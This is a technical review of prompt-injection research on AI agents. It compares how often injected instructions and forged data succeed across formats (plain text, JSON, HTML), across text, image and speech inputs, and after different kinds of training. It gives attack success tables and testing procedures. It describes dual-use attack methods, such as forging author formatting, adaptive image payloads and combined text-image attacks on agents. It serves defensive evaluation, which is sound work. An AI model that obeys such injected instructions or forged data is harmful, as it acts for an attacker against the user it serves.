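A small matched comparison by Mou and colleagues supports the view that structure protects against instruction injection. Attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free text than when they returned JSON or YAML. Mou and colleagues suggest that free text lacks clear boundaries, so a model is more likely to read the payload as something to act on. In a JSON note, a field name identifies the same payload as part of a record.

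In their test of six models, Choi and colleagues found that attackers benefit from matching the data's structure. In JSON, payloads that formed a complete false object succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, while false fields that did not form a valid structure succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. The test had no free-text condition, so the results don't show that JSON makes data injection more likely than plain text would.

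Replacing JSON with plain text would still let an attacker forge data whenever the agent relies on the text's layout to identify a source. GitHub's command-line tool can return comments as plain text, with authors' names in bold and line breaks between comments. Choi and colleagues imitated this formatting too, and the coding agents accepted the false author.

In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) tested how an agent responded to a harmful request from another agent, with or without a label warning that the message was untrusted. When the message showed its true source, a strongly worded label cut the agent's rate of failing to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. When Han added a line that made the request appear to come from the local user, the strong label helped less, though it still helped overall. The effect of this forgery varied between agent programs. The warning and the forgery were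 both ordinary text, so the model could act on either.

A direct test would present the invoice in plain text and in JSON, and try an instruction injection and a data injection in each, all aiming for the same false payment. The plain text version should still identify the supplier and the approval status, or the agent would have no trusted data for the attacker to forge. If structure both protects and exposes the agent, moving from plain text to JSON should lower the ASR for instruction injection and raise it for data injection. If JSON lowers both, structure is mainly protective in that setting, even though an attacker can still exploit it. Averaging the results for the two attacks could hide opposite effects of similar size.

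### Measuring the complexity of a format

Complexity has several parts, and a format can be high on one and low on another, so saying that one format is more complex than another isn't enough to explain a difference in ASR. The last two columns below show invented figures for the same invoice.

| Part | How to measure it | JSON record | HTML page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens the model receives | 400 | 20,000 |
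| Nesting | Levels of objects or elements inside one another | 2 | 12 |
| Hidden layers | Kinds of text that reach the model but not the screen, such as comments | 0 | 3 |
| Trusted fields | Values that the agent relies on and an outsider can't write | 5 | 1 |

The HTML page is longer and more deeply nested than the JSON record, and it has more places to hide a payload. But the record has more trusted fields to forge, so an attacker who wants to forge an approval might do better with it. Describing the page only as "more complex" would miss this difference, because it would imply that the page is more vulnerable to every attack.

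Length affects how well models read data even without an attack. Kate and colleagues merged JSON records into responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the responses grew, by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral Large, the most affected model. In the longest responses, the models were also more accurate when the answer was in a later record. These models are old, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones. A tester who lengthens a record should add harmless text on both sides of the payload to keep its relative position the same.

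Nesting and delimiter type can also have separate effects. *LatentMD* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote valid JSON at every depth tested, including five or more levels, but often made errors with Python's triple quotation marks, which look the same at the start and end of a passage. Depth alone evidently did not cause the errors. The test covered writing, and models may have different difficulties when they read nested data. An attack test could isolate nesting by putting the same invoice inside additional objects and leaving its delimiters unchanged.

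Testers should count hidden layers in the saved request, since a comment that the converter deletes can't influence the model. The number of trusted fields depends on the task as well as the file. An approval field matters if the user asks the agent to pay approved invoices, but not if the user wants a summary of the notes. More trusted fields give an attacker more targets, although they may also make a complete record harder to fake. A tester can separate these effects by first adding fields that the task doesn't use, then changing the task so that the agent relies on them.

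## Comparing the same attack as text and as an image

The supplier's invoice can also reach the agent as an image, such as a screenshot or a page image. In most matched tests, the payload succeeds less often as an image than as text. The size of this modality gap varies greatly. An image attack can fail because the model couldn't read the payload, or because it read the payload and didn't act on it.

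### How pixels become input to a language model

A language model turns each text token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table. An image has no tokens to look up, so a vision-language model, which accepts both text and images, typically cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A component called the vision encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for half a letter also reflects the word and line around it. The model then converts these vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same kind that text produces, and places them in one sequence with the user's request.

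A chat marker drawn in an image can't become one of the reserved tokens that separate turns, so the image version of an attack loses any advantage that the text version gained from using exact delimiters.

The vision encoder also spreads a command beyond the place where it appears. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, showed this in Qwen3-VL-8B by preventing the rest of the input from drawing on the positions that held the command. With text, this cut the attack's success rate from 91% and 83%, for two kinds of command, to zero. With images, the rates fell only from 53% to 47% and from 79% to 76%, and they reached zero only when the researchers blocked the whole page. Other visual tokens on the page already carry the command when the language model starts processing them. Masking the payload's own patches at that stage would be too late, but painting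 over the payload before encoding should still work.

### Reading, obeying and refusing

A model must read the words in an image before it can act on them. It obeys them only if it then treats them as instructions to carry out rather than text to describe. It may still refuse a harmful request, even when the user has told it to follow the image.

The distinction matters because fixing one failure can reveal another. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) gave GPT-4o images of 50 harmful requests in 6-pixel type. The model reported that it couldn't read the text in 35 cases and refused in ten. After they altered the images to make the text easier for the model to recognise, reading failures fell to ten but refusals rose to 28, and only one request succeeded. ASR was near zero in both conditions, but the failures were mainly reading failures before the change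 and mainly refusals after it.

Refusal also explains an apparent conflict with earlier research. In jailbreaks, where users themselves ask for harmful content, several studies found that models refused less when the request came as an image. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are weaker at both refusing and obeying when the words are in a picture. If so, putting a harmful request in an image could raise or lower its success rate, depending on whether refusal or obedience weakens more. An injected request to forward an invoice usually gives the model less reason to refuse it as harmful, so the weaker obedience should matter more and make the attack succeed less often as an image.

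### How large the text has to be

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) measured the effect of type size. It tested each of 1,000 harmful requests as plain text and as an image of black type on a white background, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The table gives success rates at some of the 12 type sizes tested.

| Input | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
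|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| Image, 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

Success rises steeply with text size up to about 10 to 12 pixels and then levels off. Above that size, reading the text is probably no longer the main obstacle, but GPT-4o and Claude still comply far less often with images than with text. The remaining difference is small for Mistral and Qwen.

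This experiment tested harmful requests rather than prompt injection. The user's prompt told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so those instructions had the user's approval and didn't compete with a separate task. The results are good evidence about whether the model can read instructions in an image, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent summarising an invoice would follow instructions written in it.

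The gap also depends on the kind of request. About 23% of the prompts contained strings that an optimiser had tuned for models that read text tokens. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images, and they account for nearly 60% of the model's overall gap. Some of the apparent difference in obedience may therefore arise because these strings were tuned for text but presented as images.

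Legibility depends on the text's angle as well as its size. Rotating the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the attack's success rate on Mistral (from 74.5% to 37.7%) and Claude (from 18.0% to 8.3%), but hardly changed it on GPT-4o.

### How to run the comparison

A matched comparison of modalities keeps the user's request as text throughout and changes only how the outside content arrives.

1. Extract the invoice's text, payload included, and draw exactly that text as an image. Drawing the original web page instead would also change the layout and could drop hidden words.
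2. Put both versions in the same kind of message, such as a tool result. A model may give more authority to an image in the user's own message.
3. Run the ordinary task on clean copies of both.
4. Check reading separately, by replacing the payload with a neutral sentence of the same length, size and position and asking the model to copy it.
5. Run the attack in both versions and compare obedience on the cases where the model passed both checks.
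6. Record attempts with wrong details separately from completed attacks. An agent that misreads one digit and pays the wrong account has still obeyed.

Asking the model to copy the payload itself is a less reliable check of whether it can read the text. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen to transcribe commands that told it to replace its answer, it carried out the command in 89 of 90 text cases. A program would score those cases as failures to read, although the model must have read the command to obey it.

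Another control keeps the image the same but changes whether the user allows the model to follow the instruction in it. When the user allowed it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed the instruction every time in both text and images, so illegible text can't explain why it followed so few of the same images' instructions when the user forbade it. Even with permission, GPT-5-nano was still much less likely to follow instructions in images than in text.

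### Six models with conflicting instructions

Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Leiden University began by writing 21 pairs of harmless instructions that a model couldn't follow together, such as writing about a cat and writing about a dog. The six models they tested almost always followed a single instruction, whether it came as text or as an image. When one instruction in a pair came as text and the other as an image, every model followed the text instruction more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

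The ratio of 300 is imprecise because it depends on very few responses. Each model answered 420 conflicting queries, so a ratio that high implies that only about one response followed the image. One or two more would have cut the ratio to 150 or 100, though the preference would still be clear.

Both instructions in this test had the same framing and there was no system prompt, so neither had more authority. The result therefore isolates a preference for text, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to models being trained to follow instructions mainly in text. It doesn't show what happens when the text contains the user's task and the image contains an attack.

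### Fixed attacks on ten models

A defence based on this preference converts all outside text to an image before the model receives it. It was tested on ten models with seven fixed attack wordings. In the document test, the user asked for a summary of a document and answers to some questions about it, while the injected text was an instruction to make an unrelated tool call. In AgentDojo, the attack was placed in the results returned by an agent's tools. The table counts a case as a successful attack if any of the seven wordings worked.

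| Model | Documents: text | Documents: image | AgentDojo: text | AgentDojo: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
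| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

The attack never succeeded more often as an image than as text, but a model with a large gap between the two can still be vulnerable. Grok's attack success rate (ASR) on documents was 36 percentage points lower with images, yet nearly two-thirds of cases were still compromised. GPT-5.5's ASR was already close to zero with text, so its small gap doesn't show that it treats text and images alike.

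Poor reading explains little of this difference. Without an attack, all ten models correctly answered every question about the documents, both as text and as images. The document test also counted an attack as successful whenever the model called the attacker's chosen tool, even with wrong details such as a misread account number.

AgentDojo was stricter and counted an attack as successful only if the details were right. This could lower the success rate for images, because models transcribed exact details in images less accurately than other words. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 99.4% of words correctly but only 92.7% of those containing digits or parts of an address, and it often miscounted the zeros in a long account number. Counting attempts with wrong details as successes raised GPT-5.4 mini's image rate from 7.7% to 12.3% and its text rate from 29.2% to 32.3%, which narrowed the gap between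 them by less than two points.

### The gap depends on what the attacker wants

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared text and image attacks with three goals, using 191 document questions and six models. The attacks tried to make the model add a marker after its answer, put the answer and marker in a set format, or replace the answer. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) for text, then for images.

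| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0.0% |

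Putting the attack in an image almost fully protects Qwen when the objective is to add a marker, but barely protects it when the objective is to replace the answer. Gemini shows the opposite pattern, so testing only one objective could be misleading. The objectives tested are also mild, and none involves a tool.

Liu and colleagues used several methods to test separately whether models could read a command and whether they followed it. On a smaller set of 90 documents, Gemini transcribed and correctly identified more than 90% of the image commands to add a marker or change the format, but carried out only 38% of the marker commands and 58% of the format commands. For Qwen, they replaced each page image with a machine transcript. The two kinds of command succeeded 71.0% of the time as the original text, 41.8% as the transcript and 1.1% as the image. Recognition errors may explain some of the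 drop from original text to transcript, but they can't explain the drop from transcript to image, because the transcript also had errors and Qwen still followed the commands in it far more often.

Attack success also depended on how the page was rendered. When Qwen was given the command to replace the answer, enlarging the type from size 20 to 32 raised the success rate by more than 25 points, as did widening the page image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. The lowest-resolution pages also reduced the quality of ordinary answers, so the attack failed more often on them partly because the model could read less of the page overall.

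Using the same wording in text and in images may still favor one format. A command that repeated the user's question and quoted the relevant evidence worked as well as any other in text, but was the least effective of three wordings in images.

### Attackers who adapt to images

Fixed payloads work best in the modality they were written for. In one of their automated attacks, Zhang and colleagues tuned part of the payload as text against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the attack succeeded in 92.9% of document cases. When they redrew the same payloads as images, the success rate was 14.3%. When they tuned the attack on images instead, it was 56.1%. A tester who only redrew the text payloads would have overstated the gap between text and images by more than 40 percentage points.

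Tuning payloads against images doesn't always work better, however. In another automated search, image payloads for GPT-5.4 mini on AgentDojo succeeded more often when they were tuned as text and then transferred to images (21.3%) than when they were tuned as images (4.0%). Zhang and colleagues therefore pooled the payloads found by two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on four of the models. They then replayed the pool on AgentDojo's banking tasks as both text and images, and counted a case as compromised if any payload worked.

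| Model | Text | Image | Cases compromised, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% | 6 → 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% | 41 → 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% | 8 → 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% | 35 → 13 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% | 35 → 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% | 45 → 44 |

The counts are reconstructed from the percentages. Zhang and colleagues describe 45 cases for every model, but the rates for the two Claude and two GPT models fit only a total of 42 cases, which is the number the human experts attempted.

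Images gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite almost no protection against the pool, which left only one of its AgentDojo cases safe, compared with about half under fixed attacks. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the text and image results differed by one case each, too little to establish a gap. Haiku 4.5 is the exception, but its text rate was measured with a modified system prompt. The researchers had told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. Under the benchmark's default prompt, no attack in their trials succeeded.

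Liu and colleagues found a similar split with a much smaller search. When an attacker could try eight prepared commands instead of one, Qwen's gap fell from 37 points to three for the objective of adding text. Gemini's gap also largely closed for adding text and changing the format, but GPT-5-nano's gap remained for all three objectives.

### A stronger attack on images

Chen, Tsai and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Meta reported in *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026) that an adaptive image attack succeeded far more often than earlier ones. In their test, the user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document, and the attacker, who controlled only the image, tried to make the model call an unrelated tool with exactly the right details. The new attack succeeded in 47% of cases against Claude Opus 4.7, 47% against GPT-5.5 and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, while earlier image attacks succeeded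 in at most 18% against any of the three. When the attacker tried to extract private information from the system prompt, the new attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

This doesn't contradict the modality gap, because the main test had no text version of the same attack. But it does show how much a low image ASR can depend on weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues' pool compromised 12% of image cases on Opus 4.7 and 17% on GPT-5.5, but their attacker controlled only the words, which trusted software drew in a plain style. Chen and colleagues let their attacker supply the finished picture and make up to 1,600 queries per case. They also put the image in the user's message. They expect the attack to be less effective in a tool result but did not test this.

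The researchers then simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a public chat channel. Adaptive text attacks succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 32% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple text attack combined with an adaptive image succeeded in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. This isn't a comparison of equal payloads, because the second attacker could use both text and images, and the agent's software wrapped text messages in warnings. But it is the more relevant result for someone defending an agent that accepts both, because it shows that a modality that is weaker on its own can make a combined attack stronger.

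Chen and colleagues also tested how text size and contrast affect injection. Against GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 5% at 8 pixels to 34% at 12 and then mostly stayed around 40%. Against Opus 4.7, it rose more gradually, from 7% to 32% at 20 pixels. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear trend. When the text nearly matched the page's colour, the attack stopped working on the first two models but still succeeded 77% of the time on Gemini, so some models may read injected text that most people and other models would miss.

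### Turning the payload into speech

If the gap comes from how models treat text, it should also appear between text and other channels. Zhang and colleagues converted the document and its payload to speech and gave the recording to two models without a transcript. On GPT-Audio mini, the attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time as text and 1.3% as speech. On Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%. Under attack, GPT-Audio mini could still answer 91.3% of questions about the recording, and Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus could answer 93.4%.

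These rates aren't comparable with those in the image table, because they appear to be averages over all 392 runs, whereas the image rates count a case as a success if any of seven wordings worked. Qwen's provider also rejected 56 of the text runs before the model received them. Those runs seem to count as failed attacks, and excluding them would raise the text rate to about 59% and widen the gap. The test used only fixed attacks, so it provides little evidence about attackers who design payloads for speech.

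### What the agent loses

Drawing text as images had little effect on most ordinary tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, success fell by 0.9 to 2.1 points for the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Two of the models had a larger drop on code. Of 100 software repairs, GPT-5.4 mini completed 66 with text and 56 with images, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 66 with text and 57 with images. Kimi-K2.6 completed 65 in both formats.

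The cause seems to be the need to copy text exactly. To edit a file, the agent has to quote the passage it wants to change, and one wrong character makes the edit fail. For Haiku, the share of edits that failed because the quoted passage wasn't in the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. Agents can try again, so far fewer whole tasks failed. Images also raised the cost of each task by about 26% to 55%.

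Long tool results can also become hard to read when rendered as images. When the researchers rendered each one as a single tall image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's ASR fell from 12% to 1%, but its utility fell from 83% to 20%, so the model might have been unable to read the payload. Splitting the image into pages raised utility to 70% and left the ASR at 1%. A much better explanation is therefore that the model is less likely to follow injected instructions that it reads in an image.

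Replacing text with images may lower a model's score on questions that combine evidence, even if it doesn't on simpler ones. In Liu and colleagues' test, Qwen answered the original questions about as well from images as from text. On questions that needed two passages, its score with images was 62% of its score with text. Four of the other five models lost little or nothing.

### What changes in a real screenshot

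The tests of plain rendering all use content that a developer could have delivered as text, whereas a screenshot starts as an image and includes a layout, buttons and material from several authors. The gap between the text and image results in these tests suggests that an instruction in a screenshot will often be less effective than the same instruction in extracted text. This doesn't mean that screenshots are safe, and Zhang and colleagues state that their defence offers no protection when the outside content is already an image.

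Layout could raise or lower the success rate. Drawing the same text inside an imitation search page reduced success by a further 6 to 8 points on three models, perhaps because the page made the words look like content. A payload that imitates a dialog box might have the opposite effect, since agents are supposed to respond to dialogs. In VPI-Bench, the success of pop-up attacks in screenshots varied widely with the site and the user's task.

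The size of the interface also matters. If software shrinks a screenshot from 2,560 pixels wide to 1,024, type that was 14 pixels high becomes about 5.6 pixels high, below the smallest size that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested. An agent that zooms in on that part of the screen would recover the text, so its size on the user's monitor isn't enough to predict whether the model can read a payload.

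In May, *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in conditions much closer to real use, with payloads placed in the reviews, comments and messages of screenshots from ten mobile apps and matched to each app's typography. Across 1,111 images, five models took the attacker's intended action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. Success rates varied more by app than by model, with averages from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, and varied most by the attacker's objective. Attempts to make the agent wait, for example, succeeded far more often than attempts to make it type text or go back.

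The study didn't test the same payloads as text, so it can't show a gap between text and images. The researchers also didn't run the clean screenshots to see how often an agent would wait, swipe or tap the same place without an attack, so some of the 23% to 30% may be ordinary mistakes. Each test ended after one action, so the results don't show whether a wrong tap would lead to harm on a later screen or have no effect.

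Their payloads are also a different kind from those in the text and image comparisons. The software that wrote them rejected anything that read as an explicit command, so many worked by making the wrong item look relevant to the user's goal. A model's reluctance to obey instructions in images may offer little protection against such payloads. How realistic a payload looked did not predict whether it worked (the correlation was −0.03). However, the realism ratings were automated and agreed only weakly with human ratings, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

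Many agents use text as well as images. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that browser agents can use both the screenshot and the page's HTML to find elements. A payload in a visible comment then reaches the model twice, once as text and once as an image. The same happens when a model receives a PDF as page images along with the extracted text.

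The evidence is mixed on whether adding a screenshot to the accessibility tree changes how often attacks succeed. In a calendar test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports success in 9 of 104 attacks with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with a screenshot added. These rates are not detectably different, but the agent completed only about a tenth of its ordinary tasks, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

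Deivasigamani and colleagues ran the comparison on Android over all their attacks, with 40 or 45 runs behind each rate.

| Agent in MobileRun | Tree only | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, acting directly | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma, with a planning step | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen, acting directly | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen, with a planning step | 58% | 51% |

Three of the four rates fell, but the drop was large only for Gemma with a planning step. Neither study tested a screenshot without the tree, a condition needed to measure the modality gap in a real interface.

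To measure it, a tester could keep the same screen and put the payload only in the tree, only in the screenshot, in both or in neither. The agent would receive both inputs each time. If the ASR were lower for the screenshot-only payload than for the tree-only one, the modality gap would also exist in that interface. If putting the payload in both gave about the same ASR as putting it only in the tree, the text would account for most of the risk, and removing the payload from the tree would help more than blurring the screenshot. A much higher ASR with both would suggest that the two copies reinforce each other, as the text and image did in the OpenClaw test.

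## Testing whether training explains the differences

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between text and images to training that teaches models to follow instructions mainly in text. Training might also explain gaps between text formats, such as email and JSON. But a model "trained on email" may have read many emails, learned to follow instructions in them, or learned to ignore attacks in them, and each of these should affect ASR differently.

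### Three kinds of exposure to a format

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge number of documents, and it gets better at reading the formats common in them. In instruction tuning, developers train it on requests paired with good responses, which teaches it to follow instructions in whatever formats the requests use. In resistance training, they expose it to attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's task.

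| Exposure to the format | Instruction injection | Data injection | Harmless instructions that the user permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Higher ASR if the model used to misread the format | Higher if the model trusts the format more, lower if it tracks field boundaries better | Followed more often if the model used to misread them |
| Learning to obey | Higher ASR | Little change | Followed more often |
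| Learning to resist | Lower ASR | Little change, unless the training includes false data | Little change, unless the model becomes overcautious |

Comparing released models can't separate these effects, because developers tend to add all three kinds of exposure together. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker. The attacks appeared in websites, email and calendar results, the output of other tools, and images. OpenAI made most of the training exercises by taking its ordinary training tasks and letting the attacker edit part of what the model reads. The model therefore used much the same material to practise working with a format and resisting attacks in it. If it later resisted attacks better in emails than in PDFs, the attack success rate wouldn't show which part of the training was responsible.

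Two models can also have the same ASR for different reasons. Suppose attacks in page images succeed 5% of the time against both model A and model B. A never learned to follow instructions in images, while B learned to follow them and then to resist attacks. If A's developer later trains it to work from screenshots, its ASR may rise. Testing both models with permitted instructions in images helps distinguish them, since B should follow the instructions and A often won't. In the permission test described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite behaved more like B and GPT-5-nano more like A.

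### Which format a model believes

The evidence on pretraining is indirect. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models pairs of contradictory claims about the same subject, each claim with its own supporting evidence, and asked which claim the models would accept. They took 12,000 pairs from an existing dataset and presented the evidence as prose, a table, a Wikipedia-style infobox or a knowledge graph (a list of subject, relation and object). They shuffled the evidence and dropped any question a model could already answer from memory.

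When the formats differed, models mentioned both claims in only 3% to 24% of answers. In the rest they picked a side, usually the one in prose. With nearly identical facts in both formats, the structured version won the following share of one-sided answers, averaged over the ten models:

| Structured format, against prose | Share won by the structured version |
|---|---|
| Table | 39.8% |
| Knowledge graph | 33.6% |
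| Infobox | 23.5% |

The preference for prose looks more reliable than the ranking of the other three formats. In a separate comparison of all four, models favoured knowledge graphs over tables.

A preference for prose matters for data injection. Suppose the accounting system's table lists a supplier's invoice as unapproved, but the supplier's note says in a full sentence that the finance team has approved it. A model that favours prose would tend to believe the attacker's note. The experiment didn't test that situation, because its two sources had equal authority and there was no attacker. Most of the models were also small, and all are now old.

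Liu and colleagues also damaged the structured evidence by replacing some of its brackets, colons and separators, without changing the facts. Models then relied on it less. This fits the results of Choi and colleagues, whose forged web elements worked less often with inexact delimiters. Perhaps models learn from well-formed documents that broken structure is a sign of an unreliable source.

It is still unclear whether pretraining causes the preference. Liu and colleagues adjusted three models so that they paid equal attention to both pieces of evidence. The models then mentioned both claims more often, but when they chose one, their preference barely changed. The researchers infer that the preference probably comes from pretraining, though they did not vary the pretraining data. Instruction tuning, which also consists largely of prose, could have produced it too.

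### Models before and after instruction tuning

The evidence on obedience is better. Zhang and colleagues tested four open-weight models whose developers had released both a base version, from before instruction tuning, and an instruction-tuned version. They ran the document test, in which the payload is an instruction to make an unrelated tool call, on both versions of each model. The counts in brackets assume 42 cases, a total consistent with every percentage.

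| Model | Text ASR, base → tuned | Image ASR, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% (4 → 11) | 0.0% → 11.9% (0 → 5) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% (1 → 29) | 0.0% → 4.8% (0 → 2) |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% (6 → 38) | 0.0% → 0.0% (0 → 0) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% (21 → 24) | 2.4% → 4.8% (1 → 2) |

After tuning, text ASR rose more than image ASR for all four models, but only two of the results strongly support the training explanation. Tuning added 28 successes in text and two in images for Qwen3.5-9B, and 32 in text and none in images for InternVL3.5-1B. The smallest Qwen model gained seven in text and five in images, which is very little difference.

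InternVL3.5-38B complicates this explanation because most of its gap existed before instruction tuning. Its base version already followed the payload in half of the text cases but in only one image case. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the results support the claim that instruction tuning widens the gap, but not that it is necessary for the gap to exist. Pretraining data may already contain enough written requests followed by responses to teach a large model to follow text instructions to some extent. If so, pretraining and learning to follow instructions are less separate than the table of exposures suggests.

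An attack succeeds only if the model writes a tool call that software can execute, and a base model that would obey the instruction may not know how to write one. Learning to call tools could explain some of the rise in text ASR. It can't easily explain the gap between text and images that remains after training, because a model that can call a tool after reading text can produce the same call after reading an image. A tester could check by having the user ask each base model for a harmless tool call, once in text and once in an image.

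The larger problem is that the two versions of each model differ in everything the developer changed between releases, which may include training on tools, conversation, reasoning and safety. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the comparison correlational.

### Teaching models to obey images

In their other experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the training directly. They started with 14,973 harmless written instructions whose answers a program could check, such as requests for an answer of a set length or layout. Qwen3.5-27B-Instruct answered them, and the researchers kept the 12,379 answers that met every requirement. They then rendered each instruction as an image and fine-tuned three models (Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen3-Omni-30B) to give the matching answer. The training data contained no attacks.

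They then ran 392 image attacks on each model, combining four documents, fourteen attack objectives and seven wordings. Image ASR rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on all three models, or roughly 50 to 75 more successes each.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of releases because the researchers chose what to change and compared each model with its own earlier version. They also froze the vision encoder, so it can't have become better at recognising letters. The language model may still have learned to use the encoder's output better, and a reading test before and after training would measure how much.

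Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment has no text control. If fine-tuning on the same 12,379 instructions in text form also raised image ASR by 13 to 19 points, the cause would be a general increase in obedience or damage to whatever resistance the models had, not anything specific to images. Text ASR after the fine-tuning also matters, because if it rose by as much as image ASR, the gap between them would be unchanged.

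Even with those controls, showing that a kind of training can raise image ASR would not prove that a lack of that training caused the original gap. The result would still be a practical warning to developers, because training a model to operate a computer from screenshots may teach it to follow instructions in images. A model update could then make image attacks more effective even if the agent's input path has not changed.

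The result is much less informative about emails and JSON records. Both usually arrive as text, so a general tendency to obey text would not explain a gap between them. A comparable experiment would train one copy of a model on harmless instructions in email bodies and another on harmless instructions in JSON fields, then attack both copies in both formats. PDFs are harder to predict because many systems supply extracted text along with page images. Learning to obey images might make little difference there if the model already obeys the extracted text.

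### Duplicate attacks in resistance training

More resistance training should lower ASR, but the number of training attacks is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The finding comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026).

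The researchers used two existing attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both language models that receive a reward whenever an attack works. Each generator attacked two small models on 560 pairs of a user task and an attack objective. PISmith found more working attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, with 7,132 against 4,282 on Qwen3-4B and 1,783 against 1,671 on Llama-3.1-8B.

He and colleagues then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to repeat the actions it had taken without the attack. In reinforcement learning, it chose its own actions and earned a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They tested the trained models on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither generator had supplied. Two of these attacks could revise a payload about 250 times. Each entry in the table is the highest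 ASR among the three attacks. The last column is for a third generator, which the researchers built themselves.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
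| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith's larger collection gave a worse result in three of four comparisons, but two of the differences are only one or two tasks. The only large gap is eight tasks, for Qwen3-4B, and even that is borderline with 40 tasks. As Zorz notes, the researchers picked these 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages measure performance on known weak spots. Because the comparison is between trained agents, it doesn't suggest that resistance training leaves an agent worse off than no training.

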